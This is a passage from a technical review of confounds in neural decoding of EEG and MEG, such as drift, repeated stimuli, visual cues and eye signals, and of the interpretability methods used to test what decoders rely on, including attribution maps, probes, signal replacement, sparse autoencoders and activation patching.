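In the image experiment each class has only one block, so holding out a block leaves no training data for its class. An image generator given the watermelons' EEG produced pictures of the correct class in 27% of cases with 50 candidates, against 2% by chance. Xu and colleagues report high accuracy in every frequency band, so they recommend better experimental designs and data splits rather than filters. The watermelon results show that a block design can produce such accuracies without a brain, but they don't show how much drift contributed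 to the 2017 result. Xu and colleagues also point to studies that decode images without this problem.

An attribution map would not have settled the dispute. Drift can reach every electrode, so a network could pick it up at the back of the head, where neuroscientists expect responses to images. The map would correctly highlight those electrodes, and readers could mistake the drift for a visual response. The network's errors can be more informative. In *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026), the decoder often confused neighbours in the alphabet, such as f and g, which aren't especially similar in shape or in how they feel to write. If people wrote the letters in alphabetical order, these neighbours were close in time, and the decoder may have confused them because it relied on drift.

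### The same images in training and test data

Random order does not help if the same images appear in the training and test data. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind, 2025) examined a popular dataset in which ten people saw 72 images from six categories, each image 72 times. A network can learn to recognise the response to each image and associate it with the image's category, without learning anything that the images in a category have in common.

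To measure the effect, they tested every trained model on new responses to images used in training and on responses to images it had never encountered. Reusing training images inflated accuracy by 4.5% to 7.4%, with the largest inflation for the best models. Models could even decode invented categories that had no meaningful difference between them. Of the 19 publications that had decoded categories from this dataset, 18 had tested on images used in training. Holding out all responses to some images for testing, instead of individual trials, avoids this problem.

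Here the confound is a brain response. The network detects how the visual system reacts to one particular photograph, so a map that highlights the visual cortex would correctly locate the signal's source but give no evidence that the network has learned the category.

### Text decoders that do not need the EEG

Decoders that turn EEG into sentences can also get words right without using the EEG, because they contain a language model that can guess likely words. Many studies have also evaluated them with teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct previous words before it predicts the next one. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) checked how much the EEG contributes by replacing it with random numbers during training, testing or both. The table gives BLEU-1, roughly the percentage of generated words that also occur in the correct sentence, for one of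 their language models.

| Training input | Test input | With teacher forcing | Without teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.3 | 13.7 |
| EEG | noise | 39.3 | 13.9 |
| noise | EEG | 39.7 | 14.1 |
| noise | noise | 39.7 | 14.2 |

Without teacher forcing, many outputs began with "He was", whatever the person had read. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (*Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, 2026) repeated the comparison with eight models on the same dataset and could not distinguish EEG from noise either.

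They then recorded two people who silently recalled sentences, some of them 16 times over several days. This time their models produced a vector instead of text, which they compared with a vector representing the sentence. For the best model, the correlation between the two was 0.17 with EEG as input and 0.07 with noise, so these models do use the recording. But the training and test sessions contained the same sentences, so the repeated-stimulus problem returns. Adding training sentences from outside the test set did not improve the results further, as one would expect if the models had learned to recognise particular sentences.

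A noise control shows only whether the output depends on the recording. A network trained on recordings from watermelons, which have no brain activity, would also fail on noise. The control is weaker still if noise replaces the EEG only during testing, because a network may fail just because it was never trained on such input. *Escaping the BLEU Trap* (2026) uses this weaker control and reports that its new model's scores collapse on noise, while an earlier model scores the same on noise as on EEG. A fairer comparison is with a network both trained and tested on noise.

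Another useful control is to run the language model alone. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) does this for MEG, using the same prompt and sentence length without the neural evidence. *EEGHyena2* (2026) compares its EEG decoder with a language model that receives the same opening words and no EEG. The decoder scored 1.58 points higher on a measure of words in the correct order. But beyond the opening words, the language model recovered slightly more of the meaningful words, and every method recovered fewer than 3% of them.

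### The arrow that tells people what to imagine

In most experiments on imagined movement, an arrow on the screen points left or right to tell people which hand to imagine moving. The brain responds to the arrow within a fraction of a second. Trocellier, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models*, investigated whether decoders use this response. Testing decoders on people who were not in the training data would not reveal this, because the arrow points to the correct answer for everyone.

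They used two public datasets, with 85 and 54 people, and trained decoders on two versions of each trial. One version started when the arrow appeared and the other half a second later. Both versions lasted four seconds in the larger dataset and three in the smaller. They compared the convolutional network DeepConvNet, the foundation model REVE, and CSP+LDA, the classical combination of spatial filters and a linear classifier. The table shows how many percentage points each decoder gained when the trial included the arrow's appearance.

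| Decoder | Training data | 85 people | 54 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConvNet | other people | +12.6 | +5.4 |
| REVE | other people | +8.9 | +5.3 |
| CSP+LDA | other people | −3.2 | −3.3 |
| CSP+LDA | same person | −0.1 | −2.6 |

In the larger dataset, when the classical decoder trained on the same person, it reached 67.8% with the arrow's appearance and 67.9% without it. When it trained on other people, it reached 57.4% with the arrow's appearance and 60.6% without it.

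There are good reasons why CSP+LDA did not benefit. It measures the average power over the whole trial, so a response that lasts a fifth of a second has little effect on that average. If the left arrow evokes a voltage v(t) and the right arrow evokes −v(t), both responses have the same power, v², so power can't distinguish them. Trocellier and colleagues also followed the usual practice of giving CSP+LDA only frequencies from 8 to 30 Hz, while the networks received 0.5 to 40 Hz, which includes the slow waves of a visual response. The comparison therefore doesn't show that deep networks are more prone to shortcuts than CSP+LDA when both receive the same input.

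The attribution maps agreed with the accuracies. For DeepConvNet on the larger dataset, the highest scores came 0.19 seconds after the arrow appeared. Two electrodes towards the back of the head, P3 and P4, accounted for 18.2% and 12.0% of the total, compared with the 3.7% each would have if all 27 electrodes contributed equally. When the arrow's appearance was excluded, the scores spread over the whole trial, and the highest were at C3 and C4, above the areas that control the hands.

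The main figures use saliency, which did poorly in the randomisation and deletion tests on EEG described earlier. Trocellier and colleagues obtained similar maps with integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which did well in the deletion tests. But agreement between methods is limited evidence that the maps are right. The maps of REVE peak about once per second, probably because REVE cuts the recording into one-second pieces and not because of the brain activity itself.

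The change of window is better evidence, because it does not depend on any map. Including the first half-second could not have improved the networks' accuracy so much if they had ignored it. The gain alone doesn't show what the useful signal is, so Trocellier and colleagues averaged the EEG over trials, without any decoder. In the larger dataset, the left and right arrows evoked clearly different responses after about 0.2 seconds. In the smaller one, the responses differed at P3 after about 0.1 seconds. These differences were larger in the people for whom DeepConvNet gained most from the arrow.

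Together, these results strongly suggest that the networks used the response to the arrow. Eye movements towards the arrow may also have contributed, since Trocellier and colleagues did not exclude trials with artefacts when they trained the networks. The later window also contains visual differences. In the larger dataset, the arrow stayed on the screen for 1.25 seconds, and a feedback bar followed.

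Trocellier and colleagues stress that the response to the arrow is real brain activity, not an artefact, so software that removes eye and muscle signals would leave it in place. Whether it is a confound depends on the purpose. It would be a good signal for studying visual attention, but it would be absent when a wheelchair user decides where to go, because there is no arrow to see. In stroke rehabilitation, where arrows may remain on the screen, a decoder that uses this response could reward patients for attending to the arrow rather than activating the motor cortex.

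### Eye signals in a foundation model

Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues used LRP maps to look for shortcuts in LaBraM. They first tested the method on a signal of known origin by training LaBraM to detect heartbeats in EEG, which it did with a balanced accuracy of 75% (the average of the accuracies for the two classes). In every run, the relevance was concentrated at Iz, an electrode low on the back of the head and the closest one to the heart. This is encouraging, but the heartbeat signal is also strongest at Iz, so the result would be undermined if an untrained LaBraM produced the same map.

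In the channel-replacement test on the paper's best network for fist movements, replacing channels changed the output by only 0.34 when each trial's channels were ranked by gradient times input, less than half the change when they were ranked by LRP. LRP therefore identified channels that influenced this network's output, whatever signals those channels contained.

For fist movements, only two of the five fine-tuned networks exceeded 70% accuracy on new people, and the average was 62.5%. The networks trained from scratch or with frozen layers were close to 50%. In the unsuccessful networks, relevance was mostly around the eyes, while in the successful ones it was high at the side of the head, towards the front. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues suggest that the unsuccessful networks had learned to use eye movements towards the marker on the screen as a shortcut.

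This explanation is incomplete. If everyone looked towards the marker, a network that had learned to use these movements should also succeed on new people, but these networks perform at chance. They more likely memorised eye signals peculiar to their training trials, which fits the overfitting that Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues describe. The successful networks are more likely to have learned a shortcut, especially since Širca and colleagues found signs of revealing eye movements in the same archive.

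Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues also consider this possibility, because the relevant electrodes lie closer to areas involved in eye movements than to the hand area. They trained new networks with different sets of electrodes, using 20 runs for each set. Balanced accuracy averaged 66.4% with all electrodes, 63.5% with only ten electrodes at the sides of the head, and 58.4% without those ten. So the ten electrodes record most of the information that LaBraM uses. The comparison would be stronger with a control that removed ten other electrodes. It also cannot identify the source of the information, which could be the eyeballs, nearby muscles or the cortex that directs the eyes.

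### Maps from decoders close to chance

The same study used LaBraM to look for new hypotheses about emotion. People in a virtual-reality headset watched scenes that ranged from horrifying to peaceful, and continuously reported their feelings with a thumb on a touchpad. LaBraM predicted from four seconds of EEG whether a person's arousal was above or below their own median. Its balanced accuracy was about 55%, no better than that of CSP+LDA.

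The maps nevertheless consistently highlighted P6, an electrode at the right rear of the head that earlier studies had linked to arousal, and a group of electrodes over the middle of the head, near areas that prepare movements. Maps for valence (how pleasant the feeling is) did not show the central group, although people reported valence with the same thumb. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues propose that arousal may involve readiness to move, but acknowledge that the network could be detecting the thumb movements. The valence maps make this second explanation less likely but do not rule it out, because reporting arousal may require different movements from reporting valence.

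An accuracy of 55% limits what such a map can show. Suppose that a network knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest. Its accuracy is then

k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.55,

which gives k = 0.1. In nine trials out of ten, the map would show what pushed a guess one way or the other, and the average would consist mostly of such trials. A network could also reach 55% by using weak evidence in every trial, and then the average map would be more informative. The accuracy alone does not distinguish these cases.

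The maps could agree between runs because of accidental patterns in the data, since the runs use the same people. A good test would be to compare them with maps from networks trained on shuffled arousal labels. If those maps also highlighted the central electrodes, the emphasis on these electrodes would have little to do with arousal.

Because the signs of the maps reversed between some runs, Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues used absolute values to test which electrodes were consistently relevant. These tests confirmed the relevance of P6 and the central group, but not their apparently opposite effects. The maps also cannot show whether more activity over the centre makes LaBraM predict high or low arousal. They justify a new experiment on arousal and movement, which would need to record thumb movements separately.

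When a network's accuracy on new people is exactly 50%, its output no longer has any relation to the target for a map to explain. The map still shows which inputs change the output, which can help to diagnose the failure, as with the networks that focused on the eyes.

### Eye and brain signals at the same electrode

An accurate decoder and a faithful map can still leave the origin of a signal unclear. Suppose an electrode near the temple records x = e + b, where e comes from the eyes and b from the brain, and the decoder's output is x. In one experiment the eyes follow the target and b is unrelated to it, while in another b follows the target and the eyes do not. The decoder has the same weight in both experiments and gives the same score to trials with the same voltage x. The map correctly identifies the electrode, but it can't show which of the two signals follows the target.

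Removing electrodes does not solve the problem, because each source reaches many of them. When Trocellier and colleagues left out the three electrodes most likely to pick up the response to the arrow, DeepConvNet still reached 84.3% when the data included the arrow's appearance and 75.1% when they did not. Including the arrow's appearance thus added 9.2 points, compared with 12.6 before the electrodes were removed.

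Controlling eye movements during the experiment is more effective than correcting for them afterwards. Earlier studies that decoded visual attention from EEG let people look around freely, then subtracted the signals of electrodes near the eyes, used channels that eye movements affect less, or removed periods with rapid eye movements. According to *Eccentricity Confound in EEG-based Visual Attention Decoding from Gaze-Fixated Neural Tracking* (2026), these corrections left some uncertainty about the influence of eye movements. In the new study, participants had to keep their gaze fixed, and decoding stayed above chance. Eye movements therefore cannot explain the whole effect, but it is unknown how much of the earlier accuracy they explain, because the earlier studies had different participants.

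Fixing the gaze does not remove a confound that is itself a brain response. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) discusses a decoder that may detect what silently read words look like instead of what they mean. The researchers changed the typography at random on every trial, but different words still consist of different letters. They also removed electrodes near the visual areas, and about two thirds of the decoder's gain remained. They consider neither measure decisive, since visual signals spread to the other electrodes. Training the decoder on written words and testing it on spoken ones would be a stricter test, because letter shapes could not help it.

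## Testing reliance by changing the recording or the network's layers

Researchers can test which signals an existing decoder uses by changing a signal, either in the recording or inside the network, and checking whether the output changes. If it does, the decoder relies on that signal. A better experimental design can remove a confound, but it doesn't show which signals an existing decoder uses.

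Many studies take the easier approach of training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a variable from the activity of one of the network's layers. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains information about the variable, but the network may not use it. Suppose a layer has two units, h₁ and h₂, each with a value of +1 or −1. h₁ follows the imagined movement, and h₂ follows the direction of gaze. If the network's output is h₁, a probe can read the gaze perfectly from h₂, even though changing h₂ never changes the output.

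A linear probe can also miss information the network uses, such as the product of two independent units, because no weighted sum of the units correlates with their product.

Širca and colleagues trained linear probes on successive blocks of the foundation models REVE and NeuroRVQ and found that even the early blocks contain task-related information. The probes can't show how much of this information the models use to make their predictions.

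### Why blanking is a poor test

The simplest intervention is to set part of the recording to zero. As with occlusion, accuracy may then drop because the network relied on the missing signal, or because its training on real recordings did not prepare it for flat electrodes.

The foundation model BrainOmni seems to rely heavily on the electrodes most relevant to each task if researchers zero them, but hardly at all if they add noise instead. As mentioned earlier, it lost 12.0 percentage points when these electrodes were zeroed, more than LaBraM, NeuroRVQ and REVE (9.2 to 11.4 points). When Širca and colleagues added noise with twice the power of the signal to the same electrodes, BrainOmni lost only 2.0 points, the least of all the models, while CBraMod lost the most, 11.3 points. The noise did not destroy the signal completely, so the two tests are not equally severe.

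Researchers can avoid artificial signals by rearranging real ones. *Probing Spatial and Spectral Grounding in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) leaves the waveforms unchanged but permutes the labels that identify the electrode each came from. It then measures how far the model's internal representation moves. A large shift means that the representation depends on the labels, although the prediction may stay the same.

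Another way to test reliance is to replace part of a recording with a real segment from elsewhere. Each piece then looks like brain activity, but the new segment may not fit its surroundings, and the replacement removes whatever else the original part contained along with the feature under study. A useful experiment therefore needs a second replacement that does the same damage but preserves that feature.

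### Replacing MEG with other MEG

Semenkov and colleagues included such a control in their study of heard speech. They asked which properties of the speech affect how highly their decoder ranks the correct audio segment among the 1,005.

To test for silence, for example, they took a stretch of MEG that contained a pause and replaced the part recorded during the pause in two ways:

- In the feature-absent condition, they inserted MEG recorded while the same person was hearing speech.
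- In the feature-present condition, they inserted MEG recorded during a different pause.

Both inserts, called donors, were the same length as the original and came from the same person and session, but from parts of the story outside the test set. Each donor replaced all 208 channels together, with a gradual transition of 20 milliseconds at the edges.

Neither donor was recorded during the audio that the decoder has to find, so both replacements make the task harder. If the correct segment falls to rank 40 with another pause and to rank 115 with speech, the difference of 75 ranks is due to what distinguishes the two donors. The rank contrast for a feature f is the average of these differences over all test windows i and five pairs of donors j:

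E_f = mean over i, j of [rank(f → absent) − rank(f → present)].

A positive contrast means that the decoder does better when the replacement preserves the feature.

Semenkov and colleagues tested 19 features. For continuous ones, such as loudness, they compared the top quarter of values with the bottom quarter. For each class of speech sound, they took the feature-absent donors from other speech sounds, so that the test would not simply compare speech with silence. They used the language model GPT-2, which assigns a low probability to words that don't fit the preceding text, to measure how surprising each word was.

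#### Correcting for 19 tests

In 19 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%. Semenkov and colleagues corrected for this with a permutation test.

They first averaged the contrasts for each of the 27 listeners. If a feature has no effect, a listener's average is as likely to be negative as positive, so reversing its sign makes no difference. In each of 100,000 rounds, they chose listeners at random and reversed the signs of all 19 of their averages together, which preserved the correlations between features. They then computed a t statistic for every feature (the mean contrast divided by its standard error) and kept only the largest. A feature counted as significant if fewer than 5% of these maxima reached its real t statistic.

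With the feature-present replacement, the correct segment also had to have a better average rank than 503, the value expected from random guessing. This ruled out comparisons between two recordings that were both damaged beyond use. The averages were between 23 and 154.

#### What the decoder uses

Fifteen features had a significant positive effect. The numbers in the table are rank contrasts.

| Kind of feature | Significant effect | No significant positive effect |
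|---|---|---|
| Pauses | silence 75.6; speech resuming 1.6; either edge of a pause 0.9 | speech stopping 0.05 |
| Sound | loudness 60.8; sudden changes in the sound 36.2 | |
| Speech sounds | vowels 38.7; fricatives 12.8; stops 9.3; sibilants 7.9; liquids and glides 1.2; nasals 1.2; schwa 1.0 | |
| Words | surprising words 7.3; invented words 1.7; word onsets 1.0 | uncertainty about the next word 1.4; rare words −3.0; random word lists −17.8 |

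The effects of silence, loudness, vowels and sudden changes were positive in every listener. Uncertainty about the next word had a larger average effect than the edges of pauses, but this effect was not significant because it varied more between listeners.

The effect sizes for silence and surprising words are not comparable, so the tenfold difference between them does not show that the decoder relies on silence ten times as much. Pauses last longer than word onsets, so testing them replaces more of the recording. If a decoder used two features equally at every moment, the one that filled 600 milliseconds of a window would have a larger effect than the one that filled 60. Each feature also has its own set of test windows, because a window is included only if it contains the feature.

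Rank also changes unevenly with match quality. A slightly worse match may lower the correct segment by two places near the top of the list, but by fifty in the middle, where many candidates have similar scores.

The features also overlap. Sibilants such as "s" are fricatives, and the quietest quarter of the audio is probably mostly pauses, so the tests of loudness and silence partly measure the same thing. Surprising words may differ from predictable ones in length and sound. Semenkov and colleagues therefore conclude only that the decoder uses MEG activity associated with these features, not that each feature has a separate effect.

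The results held across six separately trained networks. All 15 features were significant in each network, and the contrast for silence ranged from 75.6 to 88.6. The permutation test supports generalising to other listeners, but all the test windows came from one story, so the pattern could differ for other material.

#### The reversed result for random words

In some passages of the recordings, listeners heard a list of words from the preceding minutes of the story in random order. Semenkov and colleagues replaced the MEG from these word lists with MEG from either ordinary narrative or another word list. The correct segment ranked 17.8 places higher with the narrative MEG than with MEG from another list.

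They had reason to expect the opposite, because words that don't fit their context evoke an additional brain response that a decoder could use. Their explanation is that this response occurs only when a word violates an expectation. An invented word in a coherent sentence does this, and invented words did have a small positive effect. A random list creates no expectations, and the brain follows speech less closely without the support of a sentence. On this view, MEG recorded during word lists contains less recoverable information about the audio.

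This is plausible and agrees with earlier studies of how the brain follows speech, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. Neither donor contains information about the words the decoder has to identify, so the result shows only that narrative MEG harms decoding less. This could also be because the decoder was trained mostly on narrative. Comparing its accuracy on unaltered recordings of word lists and narrative would be a better test.

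The statistical test was only for positive effects, so it can't show whether −17.8 could be due to chance. The contrast was negative in all six networks, ranging from −15.9 to −18.4, but all six were tested on the same listeners with the same donors.

#### Training without a feature

Semenkov and colleagues also trained new decoders to match simplified versions of the audio. Reducing the audio's 768 features to 12 learned ones left accuracy at about 40%, while condensing the three seconds into a single vector lowered it almost to chance. The decoder therefore depends on the timing of events in the speech, which fits the strong effects of pauses and sudden changes.

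Unlike replacing parts of the recording, retraining shows whether a decoder can work without a feature. The original decoder may still have used that feature.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can replace segments only for features they can mark in the recording or the stimulus. To find features that a network has formed itself, they have to look at its layers. Individual units are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer can represent more features than it has units if few of those features are active at once.

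For example, a layer with two units can represent three features as arrows 120 degrees apart:

u₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), u₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The first unit's value is 1 when feature 1 is active and −0.5 when either of the other two is, so the unit doesn't represent any single feature.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such features. It is a small network that converts a layer's activity h into a longer list of numbers z, called latents, and then reconstructs h from them:

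z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The function σ is usually one that sets negative values to zero. In the standard version, which *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) describes, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + β‖z‖₁.

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the latents, which favours solutions where most are zero. A common variant, TopK, drops this penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each input.

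In the example, an autoencoder with latents zᵢ = max(0, uᵢ · h) reconstructs h exactly if one feature is active at a time. For h = u₁, the latents are (1, 0, 0). If features 1 and 2 are both active, the latents are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the reconstruction has half the correct strength.

The latents have no names, so researchers name them by finding variables that correlate with them. Such a correlation again shows only that information about the variable can be read from the latent. To show that the network relies on a latent, researchers have to change it and measure the network's output.

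#### Removing latents from POYO+

*Beyond Black Boxes* (Freeman, Shamash and colleagues, 2025) tests POYO+, a transformer trained on recordings from the visual cortex of 256 mice, by changing both the recordings and the network's layers. The recordings use calcium imaging, in which active neurons light up under a microscope. The mice saw striped patterns that drifted in one of eight directions and flickered at one of five rates.

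Freeman and colleagues inserted a TopK autoencoder with 192 latents just before the network's linear output layer, which normally receives 64 values. Accuracy for direction fell from about 45% to just over 40% (chance is 12.5%). The latents were more selective than the original units, with a typical latent responding to 40% of the combinations of direction and flicker and a typical unit responding to 90%.

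Freeman and colleagues then set the latents that were selective for the direction 0° to zero. The network became much worse at recognising this direction but hardly worse at the others, and the result held for twelve separately trained autoencoders. This is evidence of reliance, because the effect appears in the network's answers. But it is not very surprising, because they had selected the latents by how strongly these varied with the network's prediction of 0°. Only a linear layer separates the latents from that prediction, so latents selected this way are likely to add directly to the score for 0°.

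A second experiment concerned two types of inhibitory neuron, SST and VIP. POYO+ was never trained to tell them apart, but a separate classifier could do so from its latents. Removing the latents associated with SST lowered the classifier's accuracy for SST from 0.73 to 0.56 and left its accuracy for VIP unchanged. Because the experiment measured only the separate classifier's accuracy, it does not show that POYO+ uses the type of neuron to predict what the mouse sees.

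#### Steering EEG foundation models

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues (2026) applied the method to clinical EEG from 3,036 people. They fine-tuned SleepFM, REVE and LaBraM to separate normal from abnormal recordings and trained an autoencoder for every layer. Replacing a layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction lowered the AUROC by at most 0.017, so the latents preserve nearly all the information needed for the classification.

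Next, they looked for latents related to abnormality, age, sex and medication, and changed them in four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to recognise a concept, such as abnormality, from the layer's activity. Its weights define a direction.
2. Rank the latents by how closely they align with this direction.
3. In abnormal recordings, set a growing share of the top-ranked latents to their average in normal recordings.
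4. Measure how well one probe can still recognise abnormality and another can still recognise age.

Setting latents to group averages instead of zeros keeps each one at a realistic value. If the first probe fails while the second still works, the intervention is selective. One probe could simply be more fragile than the other, so Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues subtracted the selectivity they obtained by changing latents in random order.

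Some concepts passed this test. For others, the intervention was no more selective than random changes, and the whole representation deteriorated. Age and abnormality were particularly hard to separate.

The probes were trained on the unaltered activity and then kept fixed, so they measure what information remains readable in the layer. The published steering scores don't include the effect on the network's own diagnosis. The abnormality probe is a reasonable stand-in for that diagnosis at the last layer, but at earlier layers the rest of the network may process the altered activity quite differently from the probe. The network outputs only "normal" or "abnormal", so it has no output that corresponds to the age and sex probes.

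Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues also trained a decoder that turns a layer's activity back into a frequency spectrum. When they steered the activity from abnormal to normal, the decoded spectrum showed weaker slow waves and stronger alpha, as a clinician would expect. But normal recordings have such spectra on average, so moving the activity towards the normal average should produce this change even if the network uses something else to identify abnormal recordings. The spectrum decoder also recovers hardly any information about phase, so it would not reveal a feature that depends on the timing of a rhythm.

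#### A larger response to a larger change

Researchers can also name latents by experimenting on the recording. If removing alpha from the EEG changes a latent, they might call that latent an alpha feature. *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (Cao, Li and Zhu, 2026) shows why this can be misleading.

Across 27 combinations of model, dataset and layer, removing the alpha band (8 to 12 Hz) had on average 7.33 times as much effect on how often the latents were active as removing an equally wide control band (30 to 34 Hz). But EEG has much more power at low frequencies, so removing alpha also distorts the recording far more.

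Cao and colleagues therefore made the two changes equally large in every trial. Removing a fraction λ of a band causes λ² times the squared distortion of removing all of it. For example, if removing all the alpha causes 64 times the squared distortion of the control, removing only an eighth of the alpha makes the two equal, since (1/8)² = 1/64. With this correction, the average ratio fell from 7.33 to 1.42. It was 1.81 for REVE and 1.41 for CBraMod, but only 1.02 for DINOv3, a network pretrained on images.

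The two EEG models thus seem somewhat more sensitive to alpha than to the control band. Showing that the response is specific to alpha would require comparisons with many other bands, and calling a latent an alpha feature would take further evidence. In unaltered recordings, the latents that had responded most selectively to the removal of alpha had an average correlation of −0.07 with alpha power. Some rose with alpha power and others fell. Cao and colleagues did not test whether these latents affect any prediction.

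The same concern applies to the speech experiment, because Semenkov and colleagues matched donors for duration, person and session, but not for how much each replacement changed the signal.

### Swapping activity between recordings

In causal tracing, also called activation patching, a researcher runs the network on two recordings, copies all or part of a layer's activity from one run into the other, and lets the later layers continue from there. The copied activity is realistic because the network produced it itself.

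*Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (Maghsoudi and Mishra, 2026) applies this method to a network that reconstructs speech from electrodes inside one participant's brain. The participant spoke sentences aloud, mouthed them silently or imagined saying them. The network has a convolutional layer, a recurrent part that combines information over time, and a linear output. The correlation between its reconstructions and the correct sound was 0.75 for spoken, 0.73 for imagined and 0.57 for mouthed sentences.

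When Maghsoudi and Mishra replaced a layer's activity during imagined speech with its activity during the same sentence spoken aloud, the correlation rose to 0.95. Replacing the spoken activity with the imagined activity lowered it to 0.18. They conclude that the differences between the kinds of speech come mainly from how the decoder organises information rather than from the quality of the recordings.

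The experiment does not support this conclusion. If a network has no connections that bypass a layer, everything after that layer depends only on the layer's activity. Replacing all of that activity with activity from a spoken sentence therefore gives the output for the spoken sentence, whatever the original recording was. This would explain why the correlation was the same (0.954) whether the original sentence was imagined or mouthed. It does not explain why that correlation is higher than the 0.75 for spoken sentences in the normal test, and the paper gives no reason.

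Partial replacements are more informative. Maghsoudi and Mishra kept 16 of the 64 convolutional channels from the matching spoken sentence and filled the rest with activity from another spoken sentence chosen at random. The correlation was 0.67 when they kept the channels that had seemed most important in earlier tests, and 0.56 when they kept a random block of the same size. The same comparison in the recurrent layer gave 0.46 and 0.40. The selected channels seem to contribute more than others to the reconstruction of spoken sentences, but all four values are below the 0.73 that the network achieves for imagined speech without intervention. In the opposite direction, from imagined to spoken, the selected channels did no better than random ones.

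Replacing single units had little effect. Replacing the most influential units together improved the reconstruction at first, but replacing more of them made it worse again. This decline is hard to reconcile with the very high correlation after replacing a whole layer.

In an earlier study, *Interpretable functional specialization emerges in deep convolutional networks trained on brain signals*, Hammer, Schirrmeister and colleagues (2022) removed units instead of swapping their activity. They trained networks to predict the speed of hand movements from electrodes inside the skull. Some units became sensitive to the amplitude of the signal, some to its phase and some to both. Removing highly sensitive units sharply reduced accuracy, while removing less sensitive ones did not, which showed that the decoder's predictions depend on the highly sensitive units. The comparison would be stronger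 if the two groups were equally active, since removing a nearly inactive unit changes very little.

### Correlated features, arbitrary dictionaries and backup routes

Even a careful intervention can change more than it is meant to. In a layer, concepts correspond to directions, which are rarely at right angles. *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2* (2026) measures this overlap by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 0 for independent concepts and 1 for identical ones. If the directions for age and abnormality had a cosine of 0.6, removing the age component from activity exactly along the abnormality direction would also remove 0.6² = 36% of the abnormality signal, so a drop in the network's diagnosis would not show that it had used age.

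The overlap may come from the patients rather than the network. If abnormal recordings are more common at certain ages, the average normal and abnormal recordings also differ in age, so steering towards the normal average changes both age and abnormality. Recordings in which age and abnormality are unrelated would help separate these explanations, as they would for a confound in the original task.

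Latents also depend on the autoencoder that produced them. Suppose that feature A alone gives the activity (1, 0), feature B alone gives (0, 1) and both together give (1, 1). An autoencoder with two latents can use one for A and one for B. With a third latent, it can represent the combination separately, along the direction (0.71, 0.71), which reduces the L1 penalty for the combination from 1 + 1 = 2 to 1.41. With two latents, removing the one for A removes A from every trial. With three, the latent for A is inactive whenever B is also present, so removing it leaves A intact in those trials. A researcher could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same network depending on how many latents the autoencoder has.

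This affects the results on EEG models. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues tried seven dictionary sizes and found that the share of latents tied to a single concept varied with size and layer. They chose the size with the most such latents, after subtracting unused ones. This makes interpretation easier, but it selects the dictionary that makes the network look most neatly organized. The SleepFM-2 study also tried seven sizes, and it used only correlations to assign each latent to groups of concepts.

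Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. *SALVE* (2025) cites Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites a later paper by Gerasimov and colleagues, *Unstable features, reproducible subspaces*. These titles suggest a problem like the one with the speech decoder's branches, where mixtures of branches can span the same subspace. It is therefore reassuring that the effect of removing the 0° latents from POYO+ appeared with twelve autoencoders. Cao and colleagues mostly trained only one for each combination of model, dataset and layer.

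An intervention that has no effect is the hardest to interpret, because the network may be able to get the same information another way. Removing one of two identical latents can leave the output unchanged. Likewise, occlusion can fail to show that the network uses an electrode if another electrode records the same signal.

Something similar may explain why the classifier could still recognise SST neurons fairly well after Freeman and colleagues removed the associated latents. They found that some of the remaining latents carried mixed information about SST and VIP. In the speech experiment, replacing the moment when speech stops had almost no effect, but the decoder may still use that moment. The rest of the pause remains in the recording and makes it easy to infer when the pause began.

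Researchers can look for such backup routes by removing related features together. This is laborious, since the 192 latents of POYO+ already form 18,336 pairs, and a feature may have more than two routes. Grouping latents by what they correlate with reduces the number of combinations, but it can miss a route that nobody thought to look for.

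## From what a decoder uses to what the brain does

Interventions can show which signals a decoder relies on, but neuroscientists usually want to learn about the brain. A common argument leads from one to the other. For a decoder of heard speech, it goes like this:

1. The decoder identifies speech from a brain recording.
2. An explanation of the decoder marks region R, say a part of the left frontal cortex.
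3. Therefore region R represents speech.
4. Therefore region R helps the person understand speech.

Step 2 requires the map to reflect the trained network and the marked signal to come from R rather than from the eyes or a neighbouring region. Step 3 needs evidence that activity in R varies with the speech, because the decoder may use R only to cancel noise. It also needs evidence that other neurons use this variation. Step 4 needs an experiment that changes the activity in R and measures what the person understands.

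The strength of the claim "R represents speech" depends on what "represents" means. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, say that a pattern of activity represents information about the world if its function is to convey that information to downstream regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. By this definition, step 3 already contains most of step 4. If the writer means only that a decoder can use R, the claim is much weaker.

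### Information for the analyst and information for the brain

De-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) argue in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* that a signal is information only for a receiver that can use it. Neuroscientists tend to treat themselves as the receiver, but the receiver that matters is the rest of the brain. A neuron may fire whenever an object appears, but if its firing rate never affects anything else in the brain, the rate is not part of the brain's code for that object.

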